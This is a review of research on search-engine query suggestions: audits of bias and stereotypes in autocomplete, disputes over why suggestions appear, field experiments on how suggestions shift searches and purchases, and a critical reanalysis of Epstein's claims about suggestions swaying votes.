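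In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) expanded the method by adding each letter from a to z after the seed, as if the user had begun to type another word. The first step alone can then yield 270 suggestions. They report that the original study, by Robertson and colleagues, found that Google produced more suggestions than Bing and that they were more varied.

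The method tends to drift off topic. Robertson's software started from "abortion" and, by way of the anti-abortion film *Unplanned*, reached the query "cast of unplanned wedding". Haak and Schaer therefore cut branches unrelated to the original search term, such as suggestions about the town of Wissing when the search was for the German minister of that name. They completely excluded another former minister, Gerd Müller, because most of the suggestions were about a better-known footballer with the same name.

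### Suggestions about politicians

The longest series of audits concerns German politicians. In 2019, Bonart and colleagues published *An investigation of biases in web search engine query suggestions*, based on four months of suggestions from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for about 630 search terms, most of them politicians' names. They used software to sort the one-word suggestions into three topics by similarity of meaning, counted how many different words from each topic appeared for each name, and compared the counts between groups of politicians. They found only minor signs of bias.

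Haak and Schaer (2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, objected that this count ignored what users would notice. A word that appeared once in four months counted as much as one that appeared every day, and the tenth suggestion counted as much as the first. They replaced the count with discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure that normally serves to check whether a search engine puts the most relevant results at the top. For a name *q* and a topic *C*, it is

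$$\mathrm{DCG}(C,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{P_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *i* is the position in the list and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the classified suggestions at that position, over the whole period, that belong to the topic. The number below the line is 1 for the first position, about 1.6 for the second and about 3.5 for the tenth. A topic that always fills the first position and never appears elsewhere therefore scores 1. A topic that always fills the tenth position and never appears elsewhere scores 0.29.

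A second measure, the normalised DCG, divides this score by the highest score the same shares could produce in any order. It shows how near the top a topic tends to appear, regardless of how common it is. Haak and Schaer took the weights for both measures from the standard formula for search results rather than estimating them from data on how people read suggestions, so the scores are only a rough guide to what users notice.

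By then the collection covered 34 months, with two visits a day to each search engine, and had grown to 3,047 search terms. All the necessary personal details were available for 1,227 politicians. Suggestions on politics and economics had an average DCG of 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women, and appeared about one position lower for women. Older politicians had more political suggestions and fewer personal ones. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are of little use for predicting an individual politician's suggestions, because gender, age, party and home state together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in the scores for personal topics and 5 per cent for political ones.

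Haak and Schaer count any such difference between groups as bias because they think a leading politician's gender or age should not affect what interests people about them. That is a reasonable ideal for voters, but a gap in the suggestions doesn't show that the search engines treated anyone unequally. They also left political office out of the analysis. If more of the men were ministers or party leaders, people may have searched for their policies more often because of the offices they held.

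Haak and Schaer's study with recursive interrogation found that women had a larger share of political suggestions than men, the opposite of the earlier result. In February 2022 they collected 21,407 suggestions from Google for 55 leading politicians, 20 of them women, to a depth of eight. They propose that the first ten suggestions differ systematically from the rarer ones further down. They also mention that this study included phrases of several words, while the earlier ones used only single words.

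The reversal may be due to chance or to differences in who held office. A gap this large would appear in about one in 22 samples even if there were no real difference, and the researchers tested gender, age, party and office, each against several outcomes. Ministers then in office also had more political suggestions than others, and the test for gender didn't account for this. The larger study is better evidence of what people see when they type a politician's name, but its results don't necessarily hold for everything they could reach from there.

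A newer project, described in conference notes on snurb.info, applied the a-to-z method to 352 American politicians on Google and Bing and gathered about 47,000 different suggestions. Language models labelled each suggestion's topic and political stance. To assess bias, the models compared suggestions in pairs instead of scoring each one, because such short phrases seldom express bias openly. Using language models makes very large audits practical, but the results depend partly on what the models classify as bias.

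### Stereotypes and gaps in the filters

Baker and Potts published an early audit of stereotypes, *"Why do white people have thin lips?"*, in 2013. They typed the beginnings of questions about social groups into Google and examined the completions that referred to people. According to a summary by Ha and colleagues, completions about Muslim, Jewish, gay and Black people contained more negative stereotypes.

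A team in Amsterdam later gathered such completions on a larger scale, using Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo to collect more than 2,000 stereotypes about 274 social groups. The doctoral researcher Rochelle Choenni argues in the University of Amsterdam's *Which stereotypes are ingrained in AI language models* (2021) that these are "real, common stereotypes", since people search in private and have little reason to be polite.

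The argument assumes that suggestions reflect what people search for. Ha and colleagues cite research by Graham suggesting that the number of searches may affect suggestions less than people usually assume, and that some suggestions may not come from earlier queries. Filters also make suggestions less representative of what people search for. If a search engine removes most insults about religious groups but few about old people, its suggestions will make the public look more prejudiced against old people than it is.

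*Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023) examined the content and tone of completions about many social groups on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The search engines heavily filtered completions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples. They filtered completions about age and gender much less, and these contained derogatory stereotypes.

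Google and DuckDuckGo filtered far more than Yahoo did. In slides about the study, Leidinger gives examples of the suggestions that remained. Even where filtering was strong, "why are women so" led to "sensitive" and "controlling", and "why are men so" to "shallow" and "self-absorbed". The most permissive search engine completed a question about Jews with "cheap" and "rich". One of the stricter ones showed no suggestions for whole categories, which avoids insulting users but also withholds every harmless question that begins the same way.

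Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, reran queries that had once produced offensive results on Google. Google now filtered suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality heavily, though with gaps, but did not filter stereotypes about age or about men's and women's jobs. It filtered more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. An audit in English alone would therefore make Google's suggestions look less offensive than they are for many users.

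Rerunning old queries also has a weakness. Search companies fix suggestions that others report, so a notorious query may produce a clean result only because someone complained about it. In *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, AlgorithmWatch reports that it confronted Microsoft with slanderous suggestions and that the company said it had acted on those flagged.

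Ha and colleagues audited search suggestions on YouTube, a service that researchers had largely ignored. They wrote 84 seed queries for each of four groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people) by combining terms such as "black woman" with words such as "is", "can" and "should". After they removed duplicates and suggestions about colours or objects, 241 remained. Of these, 99 were about white people, 95 about Black people, 37 about Asian people and 10 about Hispanic people.

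The researchers sorted 217 of the suggestions by theme. All six on personal hygiene were about Black people, as were all four on money, all four on inappropriate behaviour and nine of the eleven on aggression. White people appeared mostly in suggestions about talent, such as "white men can't jump", the title of a film, and in questions about whether they may adopt other cultures' clothes or hairstyles.

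These counts are small, and some of the suggestions may have innocent explanations. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that "how often should a black man wash his hair" may reflect searches by Black people who want advice on caring for textured hair. They still suspect a stereotype about hygiene, because no such question appeared for the other groups. But practical need could also explain that difference, since general hair care advice often doesn't suit textured hair. The suggestion "run like a black man is chasing you" more clearly reflects a stereotype.

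Some conclusions go beyond what the data support. Ha and colleagues write that YouTube under-represents minorities, citing the 77 of 84 seeds about Hispanic people that produced no relevant suggestion. They concede that people may say "Latino" or "Mexican" more often. Strict filtering can also shorten the list, and in an audit of stereotypes it isn't obvious that more suggestions would be better. Ha and colleagues also write that "Black Lives Matter" was removed from suggestions that included "White Lives Matter." The absence is striking, but the audit recorded only what YouTube showed, so its data can't show whether anyone removed the phrase.

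### Disputes about the cause

A missing or unexpected suggestion can have several causes. Users may rarely search for it, the ranking may place it too low, or a filter may block it.

Sometimes the company confirms why suggestions are missing. Slate (2013) published an audit of sex-related words that Google and Bing refused to complete. According to the Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*, the journalist used software to send hundreds of queries about sex and violence to both. Bing offered nothing for "homosexual". A Microsoft spokesperson replied that harmless queries can sometimes lead to adult content and that Bing filters them for that reason. The audit alone could have shown only that the two search engines differed, but Microsoft's reply confirmed that a filter caused the gap.

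A dispute during the 2016 American presidential campaign ended less clearly. Donald Trump had nicknamed his rivals "Lying Ted" Cruz and "Crooked Hillary" Clinton. Search Engine Land's *Google says it's not deliberately filtering "Crooked Hillary" suggested search* reported that typing "lying" into Google brought up "Lying Ted", but typing "crooked" did not bring up "Crooked Hillary". Critics suspected that Google was protecting Clinton through the kind of selective removal Epstein warned about.

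Google first said that predictions depend on several factors, including the popularity of search terms. It then denied deliberately favouring Clinton, whether by hand or automatically. According to Search Engine Land, Google also pointed out that the full names, "Lying Ted Cruz" and "Crooked Hillary Clinton", produced no suggestions. It did not explain why the suggestions for the short forms differed.

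The full names are evidence against a rule that protected only Clinton. An automatic filter that blocks insults next to a person's name could also have produced the difference by accident, if it linked "Hillary" to Clinton but "Ted" was too common a name to identify anyone. This explanation is speculative, and an intervention on Clinton's behalf would have looked the same to users. Public data on search interest could show whether enough people were searching for "crooked Hillary" to expect a suggestion, but only Google's records could show why it was missing.

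Two nicknames are too few to establish a political preference. A better test would combine the same insults with the names of many politicians from both parties and repeat the searches over several weeks. Even then, a difference between parties would not prove favouritism. In the longer German audit by Haak and Schaer, politicians of the far-right AfD and of the Greens both had more personal and fewer political suggestions than those of the centre-right CDU. Favouritism towards one political side would be unlikely to affect the AfD and the Greens in the same way.

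Another possible cause is manipulation by outsiders with something to promote. Because popular queries become suggestions, they can plant one by generating large numbers of fake searches. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, examined 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo and identified more than 383,000 as planted. These made up at least 0.48 per cent of the Google suggestions they collected, or about one in 200. In tests, about 96 per cent of the suggestions their software flagged really were planted, so false alarms have little effect on these figures.

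The figure counts suggestions rather than how often users saw them, and a planted suggestion for a popular query reaches far more people than one for a rare query. Planting still seems too rare to explain broad patterns, such as the gap between suggestions for male and female politicians, but it could easily explain why an unknown product appears in one list.

Causes also reinforce one another. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google because its suggestions connected her name with prostitution. Haak and Schaer recount that the news coverage led more people to search for the rumour and click on the suggestions, which made the suggestions even more prominent. An audit at that point would have found that the suggestion matched a real and growing public interest, even though much of that interest existed only because of the suggestion.

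### Personalised lists, clicks and AI assistants

Most audits use software without a search history, though Google says that a user's past searches can shape the list. The German collection, for example, sent each search engine only the query, a language and a location. This keeps the lists comparable, but someone who has spent a week reading about a scandal may see different suggestions from the ones in the data. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) instead studied what real users saw, and found that personalisation of the results pages varied a good deal with the query and the position on the page. Such studies need volunteers who let researchers record their searches, so they are much smaller than software audits.

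Audits also don't include click data. Position weights, like those in DCG, estimate how likely people are to see a suggestion, but not what they do after seeing it.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a comparable audit of the follow-up questions that AI assistants suggest, although millions of people see them. Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. ByteDance, for example, tested whether its assistant Cici withholds suggestions in 200 unsafe conversations. Researchers also can't directly reuse the methods for auditing autocomplete, because a search box returns much the same list to everyone who types the same letters, while an assistant's follow-ups depend on the whole conversation. They would have to use conversations as the test inputs.

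The closest study to an audit of AI follow-up suggestions is *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), in which Leidinger and Rogers used prompts from autocomplete audits to test seven language models. They gave the models the beginnings of stereotypes about more than 170 social groups and measured how often the models refused, how toxic the replies were, and how positively they portrayed the group. The study tested how models respond to leading questions supplied by researchers. Nobody outside the companies has measured at scale which follow-up questions the models suggest.

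## How suggestions change what people search for and do

Audits record which suggestions appear, but an experiment is needed to show what users would have done without them. In a field experiment, a company randomly assigns its ordinary users to groups that see different suggestions. Because the groups are alike on average, the suggestions are the cause of any difference in behavior larger than chance would explain. The main field experiments on search boxes come from apps in Asia, mostly for shopping and food delivery, and none involved AI assistants.

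### Worse suggestions and fewer clicks

The largest experiment took place in a Chinese app that offers news, videos, e-books and a search engine. When someone types in its search box, the app usually lists ten suggestions. In 2021, some of these came from the company's own data and others from the autocomplete service of a leading Chinese search engine, which charged the company for each query. That year, the company removed the leading engine's suggestions for half of about 2.4 million users for 108 days (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026, *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*). The same algorithm ranked the suggestions for both groups, and the app never told users where a suggestion came from. Users saw an average of 8.7 suggestions after the removal and 8.8 without it, so the experiment tested the content of the suggestions rather than their presence.

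The removal lowered the CTR on suggestions by 4.6 per cent in relative terms, so if users had clicked in 40 of every 100 lists before, they would now click in about 38. They pressed the search button, which submits whatever the user has typed, 5.7 per cent more often. The number of searches did not measurably change, so people with worse suggestions wrote more of their queries themselves. The suggestions had been changing what people searched for only if these typed queries differed from the ones they would otherwise have clicked, and the figures don't show whether they did.

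The suggestions also affected which search results people opened. Comparing users who click many suggestions with users who click few would be misleading, because the two kinds of user differ in other ways. Lei and colleagues used only the difference in clicks that the random assignment had caused, a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{elasticity}=\frac{\Delta\log(\text{CTR on the top result})}{\Delta\log(\text{CTR on suggestions})}$$

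where Δ is the difference between the averages of the two groups. The result was 0.185, which means that a 10 per cent change in the CTR on suggestions moves the CTR on the top search result by 1.85 per cent in the same direction. For the 4.6 per cent drop in the experiment, that comes to a loss of about 0.85 per cent. Clicks on lower results moved the opposite way, so better suggestions concentrated attention on the first result.

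The method assumes that the removal affected clicks on results only through clicks on suggestions. Random assignment does not guarantee this, although Lei and colleagues write that it does. Someone may read a suggestion, type a more specific query because of it, and reach different results without clicking on it. The estimate may therefore include some of the effect of just reading suggestions.

The loss of clicks also shrank over time, from 8.1–9 per cent in the first three weeks to 3.6–4.5 per cent in the last few. Lei and colleagues think this was because the system improved, not because users got used to poorer lists. Without the leading engine's suggestions, users clicked more of the company's own, and those clicks provided data for improving them. The company kept the two groups' data separate, so the group that still saw the outside suggestions did not benefit.

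Three findings support this explanation. First, the removal lowered the CTR by about 1.7 percentage points for queries that a user had not entered before, compared with about 0.3 points for queries the user was repeating. Second, the loss was smaller for queries that many other people had entered. Third, the loss shrank even among people who were using the search bar for the first time in the experiment, who had had little chance to adapt. A test of two or three weeks would have shown an effect about twice its later size.

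### Position and timing

A second experiment in the same app lasted one day and split 250,281 users into three groups. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in an earlier manuscript of the study, report that removing the leading engine's suggestions lowered the CTR by 6.4 per cent this time. For another group, the company moved these suggestions down the list and its own up. That lowered the CTR by 3.6 per cent, more than half the drop from removing them. This figure overstates the effect of position alone, because some of the suggestions moved down will have dropped off the end of the list.

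Logs of ordinary use alone can't measure position bias, because search engines put the suggestions they expect to do best at the top. In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) studied 1.6 million Bing queries and found that the lower a suggestion appeared in the list, the less often people used it. They name strong position bias as a possible explanation, but people would also use the top suggestions more if those suggestions were simply better.

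In *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of people searching the web. Participants focused on the top suggestions even when the researchers randomized the order, according to a summary in *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (2022). People therefore look at the top suggestions at least partly because of their position. A company that wants users to ask a particular question can encourage them somewhat by moving it up the list, without removing other suggestions.

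In the Bing logs, 38 per cent of suggestion uses came just after the user had typed the last letter of a word. People typed in bursts at the beginning of each word, and many apparently looked up only when they had finished it, so they may not read lists that appear in the middle of a word, even if those lists contain the right query. This makes click-through rates hard to compare between companies. A company that counts a new display after every keystroke will report a much lower rate than one that, like the Chinese app, counts a single display per search.

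*The use of query suggestions during information search* (Niu and Kelly, 2014) analysed data from a laboratory study in which 23 undergraduates each searched on four topics. Those with less search experience used more suggestions, and all of them used more on difficult topics and towards the end of a search, when they had presumably run out of ideas. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, suggestions have the most influence on people who are less able to notice when a good question is missing from the list.

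In the Chinese app, the removal affected heavy users of search more than light users. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the experiment measured how people react when suggestions get worse, and people who search every day are more likely to notice. People who search often also may not be more skilled at it.

### Keywords that fill the search bar in advance

The CTR measures how attractive a suggestion is, but shopping apps can also record what people do next. *How Does Prepopulating Search Bars with Keywords Affect Online Consumer Behavior?* (Sun, 2025) tested search bars that already contain a keyword when the user opens the app, similar to the drafted messages in OpenAI's Codex. The experiment randomly divided 72,587 customers of a large e-commerce platform into four groups. One group saw a trending product category, one saw a personalised keyword based on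 their recent browsing, one saw a niche keyword, and one saw an empty bar. The publisher's press release, *Prepopulated Search Bars Can Significantly Boost Online Sales, According to Research* (INFORMS, 2025), describes the niche keywords as unrelated to the user's search history.

| Keyword in the search bar | Customers who bought something | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Trending category | +10.4% | +8.8% |
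| Personalised | +21% | +17% |
| Niche | little or no change | little or no change |

The changes are relative to the empty bar, so if 100 of every 1,000 customers with an empty bar bought something, about 110 would do so with a trending keyword and 121 with a personalised one. These are large effects for a word or two. All three keywords appeared in the same position, so the differences between them come from their content. A company that finds no effect from one set of suggestions has therefore learned little about any other set.

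The two successful types of keyword also worked differently. Trending keywords led customers to buy from the suggested category, but they entered as many queries of their own as before. Personalised keywords led customers to search more within a category they had recently browsed and to enter fewer queries of their own. A forum member predicted this displacement when Google Suggest reached the homepage in 2008. Sun says the lost queries offset the gain in purchases, so the net increase from personalised keywords may be smaller than 21 per cent.

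### Recommendations that widen the search

Personalised keywords kept shoppers close to what they had already looked at, but a system can also be built to lead people further from it. Zheng, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending What to Search*, studied such a system in a food delivery app with 58,519 users. For 30 days, one group saw recommended queries as well as autocomplete, and the other saw only autocomplete.

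The system collects other queries made by people who ran the same search as the user, and adds queries with a similar meaning. It then discards those that are too similar, and ranks the rest using the user's profile and recent behaviour. The resulting recommendations differ from the queries people think of themselves. The food categories of recommended and typed queries overlapped by only 32.6 per cent, and more than half of the recommendations were generic, like "fast food", rather than specific, like "McDonald's".

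Purchases rose by 1 to 2 per cent overall. The online appendix by Zheng, Tong and colleagues shows how people's searches and orders changed:

| Outcome | Approximate change compared with autocomplete alone |
|---|---|
| Generic queries that users entered themselves | +2.4% |
| Specific queries that users entered themselves | no clear change |
| Food categories searched | +1.1% |
| Searches in categories new to the user | +1.3% |
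| Orders from restaurants new to the user | +1.3% |
| Orders from familiar restaurants | −1.0% |

The two results for food categories are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. The results for orders meet the usual standard. Per 1,000 users, the group with recommendations placed about 78 more orders with new restaurants and about 40 fewer with familiar ones. This suggests that about half of these extra orders replaced orders from familiar restaurants, and the other half added to the total.

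The count of generic queries excludes the recommendations themselves, so people who saw the recommendations began to phrase their own searches more broadly, a change that click-through rates would not measure. They also used autocomplete to finish more of these searches, an average of about 14.1 per user compared with 13.3 in the other group, and typed fewer in full, 7.4 compared with 7.7.

The recommendations broadened only some users' searches. Users who had not relied on autocomplete before the experiment looked at fewer restaurants when they had the recommendations, and how much they ordered did not clearly change. Zheng, Tong and colleagues suggest that these users may have received more specific recommendations, or that the busier screen put them off. The gains in orders appeared only at weekends, perhaps because people have time to look around then.

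Across the whole app, sales became slightly less concentrated on the most popular restaurants. Earlier research on product recommendations had found the opposite. The results probably differ because a product recommendation names the thing to buy, while a query such as "dumplings" leaves the choice of restaurant open. The company later gave the feature to all its users, according to *Recommending What to Search* (2025), a summary by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where two of the researchers work.

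A simpler design had a similar effect at Meituan, a Chinese company whose app also delivers food. *Priming in Search*, published in the journal *Information Systems Research*, describes a large randomised experiment in which some users saw a list of popular types of search. These users made more broad searches and fewer specific ones than those without the list. They spent less time writing queries but put more effort into looking through the products they found. *Peer Priming?*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that page views rose by 18.6 per cent and purchases by 6.4 per cent, so users viewed about 11 per cent more pages per purchase.

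Meituan users' queries also became more like the types of search on the list. Someone who always orders noodles will search more widely after seeing what is popular. But if everyone sees the same popular searches, their searches may become more alike. Whether suggestions broaden or narrow searches can therefore depend on whether one measures variety within each person's searches or across all users.

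Suggestions can take months to change people's habits. *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment on an e-commerce platform, in which some customers got a tool that suggested more refined searches. The tool had no immediate effect on orders or spending, but customers who had it eventually bought more, especially products that were not top sellers. Lei and colleagues put the increase in purchases at 1.3 per cent over 24 weeks. Part of the increase came from searches that customers made without the suggestions, because they had learned to search better.

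When people learn a way of searching from suggestions, they gain a skill and need the suggestions less, which is about the best outcome suggestions can have. It also makes suggestions harder to evaluate. If a company withholds them from people who have used them for a year, those people will still search the way the suggestions taught them, and the comparison will miss that part of the effect. New users make a better comparison group.

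### From shopping to health and politics

Most of these experiments compared one set of suggestions with another, or with autocomplete alone. They show that changing the suggestions changes behaviour, but not how people would search without any suggestions. Lei and colleagues also caution that they studied a single setting, and that applying their estimates elsewhere requires further assumptions.

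The findings about attention are the most likely to hold for other subjects. They come from the Bing logs and the eye-tracking study of web search, and people probably also read a list from the top when the topic is a medicine. Suggestions about health could also change the questions people type on their own, as suggestions did in the food delivery app, but the shopping experiments can't establish that.

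The percentages may not apply to other kinds of decisions, and it isn't clear whether to adjust them up or down. Someone who is hungry and undecided can easily be persuaded to choose dumplings. A voter with a firm party loyalty may be much harder to persuade, while a patient who knows nothing about a new medicine may be easier to persuade than either.

The value of breadth also depends on what people are exploring. Trying a new restaurant is nearly always harmless, so a system that gets people to try more of them probably helps them. For the patient with the blood pressure medicine, a wider range of questions could include how much the medicine lowers the risk of a stroke, but it could equally include one about a herbal cure that doesn't work, so it matters which questions the suggestions add. Similarly, a list of political questions can be varied even if every question is unfavourable to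 the same party.

People can also correct for bad suggestions more easily when they shop than when they search for health information. Someone who orders a disappointing meal has a reason to ignore the next recommendation. But high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient who stops taking the medicine after seeing several discouraging suggested questions may feel fine for years. A search engine also normally has no record that the patient stopped, whereas a shopping app records every order.

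Even in shopping, the outcomes were ones the companies wanted. More orders can mean that people found food they liked, or that they spent more on takeaways than they meant to. The company in the largest experiment also planned to earn money from suggestions that carry a brand's logo and lead towards its website. Lei and colleagues report that by 2024 such suggestions were common in Chinese search engines, which had contracts with the brands. Unlike advertisements on the results page, these suggestions were not labelled as paid.

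## Whether suggested questions change what people believe

Beliefs don't show up in usage records the way purchases do, so researchers have to ask people what they think, either before and after a search or in groups randomly assigned to different searches. The best-known experiments of this kind on suggestions are about elections. They led to the claim that a search engine could turn an even split among undecided voters into a 90 to 10 split by choosing which suggestions to show.

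### The search suggestion effect

Epstein's earlier experiments showed that people click negative suggestions far more often than neutral ones. In a fifth experiment, he and several co-workers tested whether this tendency could change votes. Epstein (2023) attached their manuscript on the "search suggestion effect" to *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. *Computers in Human Behavior* published a version in 2024, according to the online bibliography dblp.

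The participants were Americans who knew little about Australian politics, so they were likely to be undecided. They read a short paragraph about each of two candidates for prime minister in 2010, Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, and said how they would vote. Most of them then saw an imitation of Google with one candidate's name in the search box, and had to click one of the four suggestions below it. A positive suggestion led to results that favoured that candidate, and a negative one to results that favoured the rival. Everyone got the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. After up to 15 minutes of reading, they said again how they would vote. A comparison group saw no suggestions and went straight to biased results.

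Epstein reports the outcome as "vote manipulation power" (VMP), the percentage change in the number of people who would vote for a given candidate:

$$\mathrm{VMP}=\frac{p'-p}{p}\times 100$$

where *p* is the number before the search and *p′* the number after it. If 50 of 100 people favour a candidate at first and 67 do so afterwards, the VMP is 34 per cent. An earlier account, by Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, gives somewhat different figures from the manuscript. The table shows both, along with the vote each shift would produce from an even split.

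| Suggestions about the candidate | 2018 account (661 people) | 2023 manuscript (340 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None, results favour the candidate | +37.1% (69 to 31) | +39.6% (70 to 30) |
| Four positive | +35.6% (68 to 32) | +48.9% (74 to 26) |
| Three positive, one negative | +1.8% (51 to 49) | −7.5% (46 to 54) |
| Four negative | −43.4% (28 to 72) | −40.5% (30 to 70) |

The two accounts probably describe separate runs of the experiment, because Epstein and colleagues submitted the 2018 summary to a conference on 19 September 2017, the day data collection for the manuscript began. If so, the second run largely confirmed the first, and the largest difference between them, in the row for four positive suggestions, could easily be due to chance.

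### What the suggestions contributed

These shifts reflect the combined effect of the suggestions and the search results. The first two rows help separate the two, because both groups saw equally biased results after one had seen four positive suggestions and the other had seen none. Their votes moved by about the same amount, as Epstein had predicted, to 74 and 70 out of 100 in the manuscript and to 68 and 69 in the earlier account. Reading four flattering suggestions about a politician closely enough to choose one made no measurable difference to the vote.

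The suggestions mattered because they determined which results people saw. In the mixed list, the single negative suggestion drew 45.2 per cent of the clicks and sent those people to results that favoured the rival. If everyone had then shifted as much as the people in the all-positive and all-negative groups, the VMP would have been

$$0.548\times 48.9-0.452\times 40.5\approx 8.5$$

per cent. The actual figure was −7.5 per cent, but only 84 people saw the mixed list, so chance could account for the gap. Both figures are small compared with the shifts in the other groups, as one would expect if the suggestions only direct people to one set of results or the other.

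Directing people in this way does influence them, but how strongly depends on what the search engine returns. In the experiment, a negative suggestion opened a list that began with the pages most favourable to the rival. A real search for a politician's name and "scandal" may bring up the accusation, the denial and a fact-check. Epstein and his colleagues designed the experiment so that suggestions led to slanted results, so its figures apply only to a search engine that slants both its suggestions and its results.

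The 2018 account also claims that the shifts happen without people's awareness. In the manuscript, 37 per cent of the participants who saw suggestions appeared to notice that the results were biased, but nobody asked them about bias in the suggestions. Epstein argues that people rarely notice such bias because real suggestions are visible only briefly, and he cites earlier experiments in which mixing a few opposing pages into the results made the bias much harder to detect. His argument is plausible for results but is still a guess when applied to suggestions.

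### The step to 90 to 10

None of the groups in the table ended near 90 to 10. That figure in the 2018 account comes from adding 35.6 (four positive suggestions) and 43.4 (four negative ones), for a winning margin of 79 points. The manuscript's figure of 88.5 is the sum of a different pair, 39.6 and 48.9, and the 39.6 comes from the group that saw no suggestions.

Neither sum is valid. When voters start evenly split, the VMP already equals the whole winning margin, as Epstein explains in a supplement to the manuscript. A VMP of 48.9 per cent means the candidate wins by about 49 points, or 74 to 26. Adding another group's shift would make sense only if the same voters went through both treatments and the second worked as well as the first.

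Some voters search for both candidates, so they could see flattering suggestions about one and damaging ones about the other. But in the experiment, a positive suggestion about Abbott and a negative one about Gillard opened the same 30 links in the same order. Someone who clicked both would have seen the same list twice, and it would probably have been less persuasive the second time.

A fairer estimate of the effect of selective removal uses the original groups. Suppose half the voters search for a candidate whose negative suggestions the engine hides, and the other half search for a rival who has one negative suggestion among four. On the manuscript's figures, the protected candidate would get 74 per cent of the first half and 54 per cent of the second, or 64 to 36 overall. The 2018 figures give about 58 to 42. These would still be very large effects in an election, but they assume that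 everyone clicks a suggestion and that the search results are as one-sided as in the experiment.

The error also affects the study's best-known application, Epstein's estimate that hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton could have moved 1.48 to 2 million votes in 2016. He starts with about 27 million undecided voters, assumes that 60 to 80 per cent of them use search engines to look for political information, and counts 23 per cent of those as people who click suggestions. He then estimates that the suggestions would win over 40 per cent of the resulting 3.7 to 5 million people, but the group he cites for this figure gained only about 24 votes per 100 people. Using 24 per cent lowers the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million votes, and using the 14 votes per 100 from the fairer comparison lowers it to between 0.5 and 0.7 million.

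Some of the other assumptions may make the estimate too low. Epstein assumes that only 20 per cent of voters are undecided six months before the election, but interprets past surveys as showing that the share is probably 30 to 60 per cent. The share who look for political information online may also be higher than assumed. The 23 per cent is the share of searches in which people click a suggestion, but someone who searches for months will probably click one eventually. Other assumptions push the estimate up. Epstein assumes that every click leads to slanted results, that no other source counteracts them, and that the change of mind lasts until election day.

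### Repeated exposure and real voters

Epstein accepts that conditions outside the laboratory are less favourable. In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, Epstein called the measured effect "likely the upper limit" for a single exposure, but argued that voters see the same bias dozens or hundreds of times before an election and that the effects add up. Television advertisements also compete with one another, but a rival campaign can't buy space in Google's suggestions to counter a hidden suggestion.

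The argument about competition is strong as long as one search engine handles most searches. The argument about repetition also has some evidence behind it. In a conference poster, Epstein (2024) reports an experiment in which people used three simulated platforms with the same political bias, one after another. The VMP was 42.4 per cent after the first, 56.5 per cent after the second and 66.7 per cent after the third. Starting from an even split, that would mean 21 extra votes per 100 people from the first platform, 7 from the second and 5 from the third. Repetition increased the effect, but by less each time, and three platforms can't show what hundreds of exposures over six months would do. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) also argue in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that similar biased content can cause larger shifts when people see it repeatedly.

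The most detailed criticism of the VMP concerns a 2015 study of biased search results by Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which the fifth experiment builds on. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig argues that the measure exaggerates the effects. In one of the 2015 experiments, 68 people saw biased results, and the favoured candidates gained 15 votes overall. That is 22 per cent of the participants, but the VMP was 48 per cent because the formula divides by the 31 people who initially supported the favoured candidate. The VMP is a reasonable estimate of the winning margin when the vote begins evenly split, but Epstein and Robertson also described it as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed, and that share is only about half as large.

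Zweig's other point matters more for real elections. In the largest of the 2015 studies, 2,150 Indian voters saw biased search results about three candidates during an actual campaign. These voters knew the candidates and cared about the outcome. Zweig calculates that the bias moved between 2 and 4 per cent of them, depending on the candidate, which could still decide a close race. Epstein and Robertson's widely quoted figure of 20 per cent leaves out people who abandoned the favoured candidate after seeing the results, on the theory that a search engine could identify such people and show them something else.

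Another critic, Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned how many undecided voters use Google to help choose a candidate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). But he called the larger issue "extremely important". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee in 2018 that the company had looked into Epstein's findings and considered the method flawed. Google also says its rules exclude suggestions that support or oppose a politician or party. If Google enforces that rule evenly, it removes negative suggestions about both candidates, which eliminates the imbalance in Epstein's scenario.

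### From the wording of a query to a belief

The experiments on elections show that people's opinions follow the results they read. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how much the wording of a query affects those opinions, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Although they did not test suggestions, in several studies they told people what to search for, which is close to someone accepting a suggested question they would not have asked.

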